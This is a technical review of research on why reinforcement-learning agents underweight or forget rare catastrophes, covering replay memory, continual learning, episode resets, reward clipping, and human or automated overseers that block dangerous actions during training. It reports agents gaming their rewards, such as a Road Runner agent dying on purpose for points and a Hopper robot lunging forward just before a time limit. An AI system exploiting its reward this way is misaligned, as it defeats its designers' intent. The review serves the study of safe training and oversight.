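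The test was a grid where lava covered some tiles in some episodes. The agent could not see the lava and received only a code for the current layout, so it could not generalise from one layout to another. ShieldPPO quickly found the best policy and never repeated a mistake, whereas every other algorithm repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. Ordinary PPO mostly stopped moving, apparently because repeated large penalties made every move look bad. Ten agents that shared one table learned faster and made fewer mistakes as a group than ten with separate tables.

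The method assumes that the environment has distinct states that can recur exactly, that the mistakes fit in memory, and that the agent learns immediately which action was the mistake. The last assumption is especially strong, because a driver may make a crash unavoidable several actions before it happens, and the agent cannot tell from the crash alone which action was responsible.

The table also makes the harm weight zero before the first catastrophe and effectively infinite afterwards. In the shortcut example, a permanent ban is correct. But if the true probability of a catastrophe were 1 in a million, the shortcut would be worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and one accident would still rule it out forever.

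To save memory, the paper suggests deleting records of mistakes that agents rarely make. This could restart the cycle of forgetting and relearning, because agents rarely make the mistakes they have learned to avoid.

### Larger buffers and continual learning

Newer work on forgetting comes mostly from continual learning, the study of systems that learn one task after another, and usually measures the loss of skills rather than caution. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a learner's predictions move when it trains on those predictions, which contain no new information. The paper proves that exact Bayesian updating does not forget by this measure. Networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, did forget, even when the data never changed. A moderate amount of forgetting made training more efficient, so preventing all of it would probably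 slow learning.

According to Panahi and colleagues, most algorithms that use replay still keep the last million steps. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking layouts in turn, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, lost the first skill soon after the second task began. An algorithm with a million-step buffer kept it until about step 1.25 million, by which time new data had replaced much of the old. A model-based algorithm forgot roughly as readily as PPO. The researchers suggest that its policy was still specific to one task, even if its model of the environment was more general.

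When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks throughout training, the agents did about as well on each as agents trained on that task alone. The networks therefore had enough capacity for all four tasks and lacked only the data when trained on them in sequence. The researchers also tried elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. EWC reduced PPO's average loss of success on those tasks only from 0.90 to 0.76, where 1 is a complete loss.

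In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied more directly how agents forget to avoid dangers. A simulated robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence, without tipping over a coffee mug. One agent used constrained policy optimisation, which is designed to keep expected harm below a set limit. Its violations rose sharply when the task changed from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They rose again when the agent returned to the button task.

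The first rise may only reflect unfamiliar movements. The second is better evidence of forgetting, because the agent had already practised pushing the button with the mug in the way. A version of EWC with a penalty for tipping the mug avoided both rises, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for the other agent. An arm that rarely completes a task may have fewer chances to hit the mug, so the absence of these rises is weak evidence that it remembered the danger. Tipping the mug was also common in training, unlike a rare catastrophe.

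### Large pretrained models

Results for large models conflict. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) took robot-control models pretrained on large datasets and trained them on one manipulation task after another. In each of three sets of tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of one percentage point or less. The models forgot much more when the researchers removed any one of three conditions: pretraining, training on data from the current policy, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them.

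Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found substantial forgetting in models that work with images and text. They argue that earlier studies underestimated it by using narrow tasks or ones the models might already have seen in pretraining. A common safeguard penalises a model for departing from its earlier behaviour, using the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They found that this did not prevent forgetting, because the penalty covers only data from the current task. The penalty would have the same limitation for an agent that avoids a danger, since the agent's current data contain no dangerous states.

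They also prove that the expected loss on an earlier task is at most B√(HD/2), where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of steps in a response, and D is the average divergence on the earlier task's data. The bound grows with B, so it is hard to use when the stakes are high. For a one-step task with B = 50,000, D would have to stay below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to guarantee an expected loss of less than 1.

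Making a model larger may not be enough to reduce forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that larger models faced the same trade-off between gains on a new task and losses on old ones, though it tested this with supervised training on example answers. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found that the effect of size depends on how much a network's internal features change during training, and it cites earlier work in which longer training removed the benefit of size.

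None of these studies of large models tested whether a model keeps avoiding a rare catastrophe through long stretches of safe training, and their measurements are too coarse to answer that question. In one of Hu and colleagues' sets of tasks, the average loss was 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. Half a point matters little for a parking or gripping skill, but a half-point rise in the probability of a catastrophe with a penalty of 50,000 would add 250 to the expected penalty per decision. Pretraining might protect against this, because a model may have learned about a danger from text as well as from its own accidents, but it is unknown whether that knowledge keeps guiding its actions after long training without accidents.

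## What resets and ended episodes remove from the cost of a catastrophe

So far, every catastrophe has subtracted its full loss of 50,000 from the agent's return. In many training tasks, however, when a robot falls or a car crashes, the episode ends and the environment resets to a starting state. If the reward function has no separate penalty for the disaster, the agent loses only the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode. It can then put far too little weight on the harm even after thousands of disasters, with every one kept in its training data.

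### What an ended episode costs the agent

After an ordinary step, Q-learning moves its estimate towards r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. After a step that ends the episode, it moves the estimate towards r alone, because a terminal state has a value of zero. When an episode ends, the agent therefore loses γV(s′), the discounted value of the future it would otherwise have had.

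Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward on every step of a task with no time limit. At γ = 0.99, its future is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

A catastrophe that ends the episode replaces this with zero, so returns fall by about 100. A risk-neutral agent that knows the odds then has a harm weight of about 100, although the true harm is 50,000. If it comes to the shortcut during this task, it compares a gain of 1 with an expected loss of 100/10,000 = 0.01, and takes the shortcut. It would still take it if the probability of catastrophe were 1 in 200, although each trip would then cause an expected harm of 250.

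The figure of 100 depends on the discount factor and on how well the agent is doing, so the designer did not choose it directly. An agent that earns 0.1 per step, perhaps because it has just started training, loses only 10. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the loss from 100 to 1,000, but a loss of 50,000 would require a γ of 0.99998. Multiplying every reward by 500 would not help, because the gain from the shortcut would grow by the same factor.

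The loss also shrinks as a time limit approaches, if the agent treats any reward after the limit as zero. With n steps left, the loss is (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

| Steps left | Loss if the episode ends now |
|---|---|
| No limit | 100 |
| 500 | 99 |
| 100 | 63 |
| 10 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 1 |

With one step left, the agent would take the shortcut at any probability of catastrophe short of certainty.

A reward of −1 per step reverses the effect. The agent's future is worth −100, so a catastrophe that ends the episode gains it 100. Designers often use a small negative reward per step to make an agent finish quickly, as in the cliff-walking task. If a fall there had ended the episode without a penalty, the agent's best strategy would have been to step off the cliff as soon as it could.

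Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this for AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run exactly. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no observations and takes no actions. An agent that maximises expected reward values death the same as being stuck forever in a state with a reward of 0. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids any action certain to kill it if rewards are never negative, but takes such an action whenever one is available if all rewards are negative. Subtracting 1 from rewards that range from 0 to 1 changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

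Martin and colleagues also studied agents that have to learn about their environment. Each time such an agent survives a risk, it becomes more confident that the environment is safe, because the only evidence of danger would be its own death. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that the shortcut is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing it on each trip. After surviving 30,000 trips, it would put the chance that the shortcut is dangerous at about 5%, even if it really is dangerous.

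Training with resets avoids this problem because the program keeps the data from episodes that ended in death. A learner can then estimate how often a catastrophe happens, but not how bad it is, because the reset removes the consequences.

### True ends, time limits, punishments and lasting harm

Zero is sometimes the right value for what follows an episode's last step, but it can also be badly wrong. The table uses a reward of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and no separate penalty.

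| Situation | What happens afterwards | Loss the learner registers |
|---|---|---|
| True end | The agent can never act again | About 100 |
| Time limit treated as an end | The task would have continued | Less than 100, falling towards 0 near the limit |
| End imposed as a punishment | The task could have continued, but the designer stops it | About 100 |
| Harm that outlasts the episode | The damage continues after the reset | 0 |

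A crash that destroys a robot helicopter truly ends the agent's task. The agent will earn no more reward, so zero is the correct value for its future. But this value leaves out any harm to people under the helicopter.

Time limits cause a different error. Designers often stop a simulation after a fixed number of steps so that the agent sees a variety of situations, although the real task has no such limit. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) say it is a common mistake to treat these stops as true ends. In one of their examples, an agent in state A can stay, for a reward of 0, or jump to state B, for a reward of 1. State B is a trap where every further step gives −1. An agent that receives the remaining time as an input learns to wait in A and jump on the last step, so it collects the 1 and the episode ends before the trap gives any negative reward.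 If the task continued indefinitely at γ = 0.99, the same jump would be worth 1 − 99 = −98.

The same thing happened in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When episodes were limited to 300 steps and the agent was given the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

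Pardo and colleagues correct the mistake by changing the update at a time limit. The learner uses r + γV(s′) there, as on any other step, and uses r alone only when the environment itself ends the episode. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping, where "bootstrapping" means updating one estimate from another. With it, an agent trained on Hopper episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from the correction in simulated walking tasks, particularly those where agents often reached the time limit. In the example with 1 unit of reward per step, the correction keeps the loss from a catastrophe at about 100 units right up to the limit. It cannot raise the loss above 100, because it restores only the agent's own future reward.

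Some tasks have a real deadline, and an agent may be right to take more risk as it approaches. In another example from Pardo and colleagues, a car has to reach an exit nine places ahead in a queue. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place with probability 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 80% but has a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. Suppose the car is one place from the exit, and that in the remaining 10% of cases overtaking leaves it where it was. With two steps left, the car has a 90% chance of success if it stays in the queue first and then overtakes if it still needs to, and an 88% chance if it overtakes from the start. With one step left, staying gives a 50% chance and overtaking gives 80%, so the car should overtake. This is the best policy for the reward as written, but only because the reward includes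 no penalty for a collision beyond the lost chance to reach the exit.

A designer can also end an episode deliberately to discourage something. In Hopper, the episode ends when the robot's body drops below 0.7 metres, although the simulator could keep running with the robot on the ground. The lost future reward then acts as a penalty, sometimes a strong one. When Pardo and colleagues trained an agent without discounting or information about the remaining time, it learned to stay in place and collect the small bonus for not falling. But as described above, the size of such a penalty depends on the agent's success, and the penalty shrinks near a time limit and becomes a gain if rewards are negative. A designer who wants a total loss of 50,000 has to subtract the missing 49,900 from the last reward as an explicit penalty.

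An explicit penalty works only if the training program detects the catastrophe before the episode ends. Suppose the shortcut agent drives a tanker, and the catastrophe is a slow leak that reaches a reservoir the next day. The episode ends with a reward of 1 when the tanker arrives, and the next one starts with a clean tanker. Trips with a leak get the same reward as trips without one, so the agent's harm weight is zero. More experience, better memory, a higher discount factor or partial-episode bootstrapping would not change this. A crash that destroyed the tanker would at least take away the agent's future reward.

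### Clipped rewards

The learning algorithm may shrink even an explicit penalty. Experiments by Saunders and colleagues showed how clipping rewards to between −1 and +1 can do this. If a designer adds −50,000 to the last reward of an episode and the algorithm clips that reward to −1, the total loss rises only from about 100 to about 101.

Clipping became common with DQN, the deep Q-network from the previous section. Its designers wanted one set of training parameters to work for many Atari games whose scores differ enormously. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, explain that clipping makes an agent maximise the number of rewards it receives instead of their total size. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost is worth up to 1,600 points and a pellet is worth 25, but both give the agent a reward of 1, so it has no reason to prefer ghosts. According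 to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve.

DQN also clipped the error in each update, meaning the difference between the new estimate and the old one, to between −1 and +1. This alone is enough to remove almost all the weight of a rare catastrophe. Suppose the algorithm leaves the shortcut's rewards unclipped, so that an uneventful trip gives 1 and a catastrophic one gives −49,999. Each catastrophe can now pull the estimate Q down only as hard as an error of 1 would. The estimate settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

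0.9999 × (1 − Q) = 0.0001 × 1

This gives Q ≈ 0.9999, but the true value is −4. The harm weight is about 1, and it would be the same for a catastrophe a thousand times worse. More training does not help, because the estimate converges to this value.

Clipping has practical benefits. Without it, the size of DQN's updates varied by more than six orders of magnitude across 57 games, so no single step size suited all of them. Large updates can also damage what a network has already learned. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) reports a similar benefit in tasks where a simulated machine has to hold a target position. Capping the penalty's velocity term reduced the influence of rare high-speed samples on the value estimates and restored much of the performance where training on the uncapped reward had failed. However, the rare, extreme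 samples that destabilise learning may also be the only evidence of a catastrophe.

Van Hasselt and colleagues propose replacing clipping with Pop-Art, which rescales the network's targets using a running mean and standard deviation and adjusts the last layer so that the rescaling does not change the network's predictions. They tested it on a number-prediction task in which most targets were at most 1,023 but every thousandth was 65,535. Ordinary training needed a small step size to handle the large targets, which slowed learning on all the others. Pop-Art worked with a step size ten times larger and had much lower errors. On the Atari games, it did slightly better overall than clipping, and its Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts.

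Pop-Art therefore lets the value estimates reflect a large penalty at close to its real size. The penalty still has to occur in training, and one event in 10,000 is ten times rarer than the large targets in van Hasselt and colleagues' test. A single loss of 50,000 would also increase the scale so much that ordinary differences of 1 would be tiny by comparison and could be harder to learn.

### Irreversible actions and training without resets

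Resets also hide the difference between reversible and irreversible mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that theoretical work on online reinforcement learning usually assumes either that no action is irreversible or that the agent starts afresh each episode. A laboratory can satisfy these assumptions, but Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet new situations outside the laboratory without this protection.

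The first assumption is called ergodicity. An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, informally describe such an environment as one where any mistake can eventually be forgiven. They note that most guarantees for exploration algorithms depend on ergodicity, although most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much. For example, a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot recover on its own.

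A reset makes a task look ergodic to the learner, meaning that any state seems reachable from any other. Suppose a simulated Mars rover drives into a crater it can't climb out of, and the program returns it to base at the end of the episode. The rover learns that driving into a crater loses it the rest of one episode, when on Mars it would lose the rest of the mission.

Moldovan and Abbeel instead require the agent to preserve a way back. They call a policy δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time could still return to its starting state with probability at least δ. Checking whether such a policy exists is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can check efficiently. They tested it on a map of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, using a simulated rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. With an ordinary exploration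 algorithm, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and could learn nothing more. Measured by the reduction in uncertainty about the terrain, the safe explorer learned more than twice as much at δ = 0.98 and about eleven times as much at δ = 0.70.

This approach gives limited protection against catastrophe. The agent needs a reasonable prior idea of where the dangers are, which the rover had from satellite data. The parameter δ also limits the probability of not getting back, regardless of how much harm that would do. If a catastrophe on the shortcut left the agent unable to return, δ = 0.98 would still allow about 200 trips, with an expected harm of about 1,000. Setting δ to 1 would rule out the shortcut, but it made exploration impossible on the Mars map. Safety here also depends only on what the state describes. The rover's state was its location, so a trip counted as safe if the rover could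 return to base, even if it had damaged something on the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation, by starting from states known to be safe and expanding outwards.

Another option is to train without routine resets, so that the agent has to deal with the consequences of its actions. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) did this with a tenth-scale car driving off-road at high speed, which received outside help only after a catastrophic failure. A risk-neutral agent trained this way may still not learn to be cautious, because rare failures such as crashes and rollovers often contribute little to the expected return. Stachowicz and Levine give this as a reason to use a risk-sensitive objective.

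They therefore trained the car to maximise its conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst fraction of possible outcomes. They also limited its speed until its predictions at higher speeds became reliable. The car had fewer than half as many failures during training and ended up more than 10% faster. This is good evidence that caution need not reduce performance, but these failures were common enough for the car to learn from.

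Risk aversion of this kind does not fully correct for an ended episode. Suppose the agent that loses only 100 in a catastrophe ranks options by the average of their worst 1% of outcomes. All the catastrophes fall within that 1% and make up a hundredth of it, so the average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0, which ties with the safe route. This raises the agent's harm weight a hundredfold to 10,000, which is still only a fifth of the true loss.

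### Caution from the agent's own lost future

The best evidence that ended episodes can teach caution comes from *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026). Chen studied a risk-neutral agent that moves along a line with a catastrophe at position 0, which it can never leave. At each step, its reward is the change in its position. In the main example, a safe action always moves the agent up by 1, while a gamble moves it up by 24 with probability 65% and down by 30 otherwise. The gamble gains 5.1 on average, about five times as much as the safe action.

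With a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy is nevertheless to play safe in all 30 positions from which a lost gamble would reach the catastrophe, and to gamble further away. The agent has no built-in dislike of risk. It is cautious because a catastrophe would end its chance to keep gambling profitably. Chen found this pattern across many growing environments, where both actions move the agent away from the catastrophe on average, but in declining ones the agent gambles near the catastrophe. In the main example, a Q-learning agent that did not know the odds learned nearly the same values.

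This is a serious objection to the idea that a reset leaves an agent indifferent to disaster. An agent with a valuable future has a reason to protect it, and ordinary reinforcement learning can learn to do so without a special rule. But the Q-learning agent trained for 500,000 episodes and chose at random half the time, and each gamble near the edge had a 35% chance of ending in catastrophe. It therefore had far more opportunities to learn about the danger than an agent facing a 1-in-10,000 risk.

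The main example also includes a penalty, because the catastrophe has a value of −100 instead of 0. Without the penalty, the agent would be less cautious, since the loss of future reward alone would not keep it from gambling at position 15. Let v be the value of being at position 31, just outside the danger zone. Walking there from position 15 takes 16 safe steps and is worth 11.2 + 0.44v. Gambling at once is worth at least 5.1 + 0.62v, so it is better if v is more than about 34. If the catastrophe has a value of 0, v is at least 49, because an agent could earn that much by gambling on every step from position 31.

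Chen also measures the ratio of how much a loss lowers the agent's value to how much a win raises it. Far from the catastrophe in the main example, this ratio is about 2.23, close to a well-known estimate for people. But changing the value of the catastrophe did not change the ratio at that distance. An agent can therefore look as averse to losses as a person, even if its aversion doesn't reflect how bad the catastrophe is.

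In the main example, the agent's future reward is worth at most 5.1/(1 − 0.95) = 102. Including the penalty of 100, a catastrophe can lower its return by at most about 202. That figure would be the same if the catastrophe also killed everyone nearby, unless the designer increased the penalty to account for those deaths.

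## Human intervention to block catastrophes during training

A reinforcement learner that has to experience a catastrophe to find out how bad it is cannot safely train on a public road, where the damage can't be undone. Learner drivers can practice there because an instructor sits beside them and brakes when necessary. Saunders and colleagues, whose Atari experiments are described in the first section, tried the same arrangement with reinforcement learners. They called it HIRL (human intervention reinforcement learning) and aimed to train an agent without a single catastrophe.

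A penalty cannot prevent every catastrophe, because the agent learns nothing from it until the first one happens. Saunders and colleagues considered two other options. The agent could make its mistakes in a simulator, but its learning would have to transfer to the real world, and simulators are bad at reproducing people, who are often the ones at risk. The agent could also start by imitating a careful human, which is much safer, but small deviations can still be dangerous, and later reinforcement learning can introduce dangerous behaviour. They concluded that only a human ready to step in could prevent every catastrophe.

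### The overseer and the Blocker

HIRL places a human overseer between the agent and its environment. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The overseer looks at the current state and the proposed action and decides whether the action is catastrophic.
3. If it is not, the action goes ahead and the agent receives the ordinary reward.
4. If it is, the overseer sends a safe action to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward.
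5. The program stores the state, the proposed action and the overseer's decision.

The overseer's decisions define what counts as a catastrophe, so nobody has to write down a definition. The overseer should block only actions that are unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, the overseer should let a car drive too slowly while it learns, but stop it from hitting a pedestrian.

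No human can watch an agent for 100 million steps, so the stored decisions are used to train a Blocker, a classifier that imitates the overseer. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than stopping a harmless action, so Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a Blocker that stops anything slightly suspicious, then relaxing it until the agent can learn the task. The Blocker permanently replaces the human, so it still protects the environment if the agent makes a random move or forgets a danger.

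HIRL's two main requirements are that the environment runs slowly enough for a person to react and that a correction at the last moment can prevent the catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues call catastrophes that can be prevented this way locally avoidable. In Pong, a paddle that is about to enter a forbidden part of the screen can still move away, but a player about to lose a point often can't prevent it because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier.

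### Results in three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome in each Atari game to count as a catastrophe, because nothing that happens in these games is a real one.

| Game | Outcome treated as a catastrophe | What happened to a blocked action | Catastrophes under HIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up instead | None |
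| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move went ahead without the shot | None |
| Road Runner | The player's character dies on Level 1 | The agent had to choose again | 0.0001 per frame |

Two of the researchers oversaw the agents for about four hours at the start of training, with the games slowed down. The Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. This is expected in Pong, because the ordinary game gives a player no reason to avoid the bottom of the screen.

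The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with different network designs and by one that used a different learning algorithm. It even stopped an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is good evidence that a Blocker can be reused, although the forbidden zone in Pong is a very simple danger.

Deaths were harder to prevent in Road Runner. Without oversight, the agent died on Level 1 at a rate of 0.005 deaths per frame. HIRL cut this fiftyfold to 0.0001, but at that rate 16 million frames of play would still include about 1,600 deaths. The agent could also raise its score by dying, which Saunders and colleagues call the score exploit. If the character dies at the right moment, the game repeats part of Level 1, where an agent can earn more points than on Level 2 until it has mastered Level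 2.

An early version of the Blocker kept deaths very rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight, because the Blocker failed in situations unlike its training data. The Blocker also determined the agent's penalties, so a death it missed could still earn the agent extra points. A few wrong labels had caused most of the deaths. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

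### Penalties without blocking

Saunders and colleagues compared HIRL with the penalty-only training from the first section, which penalized the agent for catastrophes but did not block them. The penalty-only agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight, but in all three games it kept causing them at a low rate that did not appear to be falling to zero. It also learned more slowly than the HIRL agent and scored much lower.

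In Pong, the agent probably kept attempting catastrophic actions because it picked its actions at random from its policy's probabilities, and because of the cycle of forgetting that intrinsic fear is meant to break. Saunders and colleagues tested both explanations on a HIRL agent that had mastered the game. They counted how often it attempted a catastrophic action that the Blocker then stopped, with and without random action choice and with and without further learning.

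| How the agent chose | Further learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | On | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | On | 0.079 |
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | Off | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | Off | 0 |

Removing the random choice while learning was on increased the attempts more than sixfold, though it would have reduced them if chance were the main cause. One possible reason is that when training makes the dangerous action the most probable one, an agent without randomness picks it every time. Switching off learning reduced the attempts whether or not the agent chose randomly. After the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between about one in a billion and 0.3.

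Continued training therefore caused most of the attempts. Saunders and colleagues interpret this as strong evidence of catastrophic forgetting, which is the most likely explanation. But switching off learning also stops any general instability in training, so the test does not separate forgetting from other kinds of instability. Repeatedly training the agent on old examples of penalised actions would help separate them, since it should prevent only forgetting.

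HIRL never removes the Blocker because even rare attempts at catastrophe by an agent that has mastered a game can make the expected harm large. At 0.012 attempts per episode, the expected harm would be 600 units per episode if each attempt succeeded and did 50,000 units of harm.

### How rarity starves the Blocker

Human oversight has its own problem with rare events. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time, C, with a simple formula:

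C = t × ρ × N

The overseer's total time is t × ρ × N, where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ (rho) is the number of observations the overseer sees for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples. The total was 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

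The work took only an afternoon because a new agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had avoided the zone this well from the start, perhaps because of earlier training on a similar game, the overseer would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds to teach the Blocker this one very simple rule. That is about 110 days without a break, or more than 300 eight-hour working days.

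Because catastrophes are rare, the Blocker therefore has few examples to learn from, just as the agent does. In the shortcut example, suppose every catastrophe gives a last-moment warning and the overseer can recognise only this warning. Collecting 120 examples would then take about 1.2 million trips.

Testing the Blocker takes even more examples. By the rule of three, a Blocker that catches all of 120 new catastrophic examples could still miss up to 2.5% of catastrophes. To lower this bound to 1 in 1,000, it would have to catch all of 3,000 examples. An overseer could collect that many in about 110 hours at the rate in early Pong, but it would take more than seven years at the later rate. Even then, the bound would apply only to catastrophes that resemble the ones in the test.

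Blocking can make examples of catastrophes harder to collect. In Space Invaders, the player starts on the left. When the overseer blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it, where it received no penalties, and didn't go under the other two barriers for many episodes. Saunders and colleagues estimated that an overseer would have needed about 70 hours to collect examples for all three barriers. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. This was easy in a game, but someone had to know in advance where the agent would encounter the other dangers.

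They also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms. They estimated that an agent of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all of those rooms, and that a human would have to watch for at least a year. At 0.8 seconds per frame, watching would take about two and a half years.

An agent that learned faster would reach every danger sooner, but it could also increase the overseer's work, because an agent that quickly learns to avoid a danger provides fewer examples of it. Saunders and colleagues also suggest using classifiers that need fewer examples, having overseers explain why an action is catastrophic, and calling in the human only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar situation. For this last remedy, the program that calls the human must never miss a new danger, which is close to the problem the Blocker already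 had.

### Replacing the human with a backup controller

Later researchers tried to reduce how much work humans had to do. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes a method similar to HIRL that trains a classifier to recognise unsafe states. When the classifier detects one, a policy learned from human demonstrations takes control. The agent also learns from each intervention, using the safe policy's actions as examples of good behaviour.

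*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method that blocks risky actions without a human overseer. It starts with a backup controller that is safe from the starting state, such as one that brings a robot to a stop. For each action the agent proposes, SAILR estimates the risk of an unsafe outcome if the agent takes the action and the backup controller then takes over, and the risk if the backup takes over immediately. If the first risk exceeds the second by more than a set amount, SAILR blocks the action and the backup controller takes over. For the agent, the episode ends there with a penalty.

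Wagener and colleagues prove a limit on how dangerous the trained agent can be after the program stops intervening:

risk of the agent alone ≤ risk with intervention + ε/P

P is the size of the penalty, and ε is how far the agent's expected return in the training task falls short of the best possible return. The main result uses P = 1. Suppose rewards are at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so returns cannot exceed 100. An agent with ε = 1 would be very good at the task, but the limit would allow it any additional risk up to certainty. With P = 50,000, the same ε limits the additional risk to 1 in 50,000, the break-even probability in the shortcut example.

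A larger penalty also weakens the performance guarantee. If a good policy would trigger an intervention with probability 0.001, an agent trained with P = 50,000 could earn up to about 51 units less than that policy, out of a maximum of 100. Getting within 1 unit of the best return is also harder when some episodes end with −50,000.

In simulated robot tasks, SAILR caused far fewer safety violations during training than the standard methods, in one task by orders of magnitude. One result also shows that an agent can train without violations and still not learn to act safely on its own. A running robot had to keep part of its body within a certain range of heights, and a simple rule blocked any action about to take it outside a slightly narrower range. The agent had no violations during training but was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the rule.

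Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule left the agent in some states where it blocked every action. The agent cannot avoid the penalty in such a state, but it may still learn to enter one because of the reward it earns on the way. A rule that planned several steps ahead intervened while the agent still had a permitted alternative, and agents trained with it stayed safe on their own.

SAILR avoids the human labour in the HIRL formula only because it starts with knowledge that HIRL gets from the overseer. Someone has to specify which states are unsafe and provide a backup controller, and the program must estimate the risk of an action before the agent takes it. If the catastrophe is rare, the program would be short of data for that estimate, just as the agent is for its own.

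### Learning to drive with a human at the wheel

Human intervention has since become a practical way to train agents outside games. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, used it to train a driving agent without a reward function. A human driver takes over whenever the agent does something risky or poor. The program moves its value estimates towards +1 for the driver's action and −1 for the agent's rejected action, and ordinary reinforcement learning spreads these values to earlier states.

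In a driving simulator, this agent had about 32 collisions in 50,000 training steps, with a human driving roughly 30% of the time. Of three agents trained for a million steps without human help, the best had about 7,440 collisions and the worst about 45,120. Per step, the best of these collided about 12 times as often as the agent with human help, and the worst about 70 times as often. A human who drove all 50,000 steps had 23 collisions, so there was little room for further improvement.

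Li and colleagues then trained a real vehicle on campus roads for 100,000 steps, which took two to three hours. Takeovers became less frequent as the vehicle learned to drive straight, then rose sharply at around step 50,000, when it first had to deal with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By step 80,000 it could complete the route without help. If the human had stopped supervising at step 40,000 because takeovers had become rare, no one would have been able to intervene when the vehicle first encountered pedestrians.

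The agent in the simulator still averaged 0.31 crashes per test episode after training. That was fewer than the best unaided agent's 0.47, but far too many if a crash is a catastrophe. The takeover signal also does not distinguish degrees of harm, since a rejected action gets a value of −1 whether the driver prevented a scratch or a death.

### Robots and stalled progress

In robotics, the most influential of these systems is probably HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. An operator watches a robot arm learn a task, such as inserting a memory card or assembling a shelf, and takes control when the arm gets stuck or heads for a state it could not recover from. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves. The robots reached a 100% success rate on every task,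 usually after one to two and a half hours of training, though the hardest task took six. Robots trained only to imitate a similar amount of human data averaged 49.7%.

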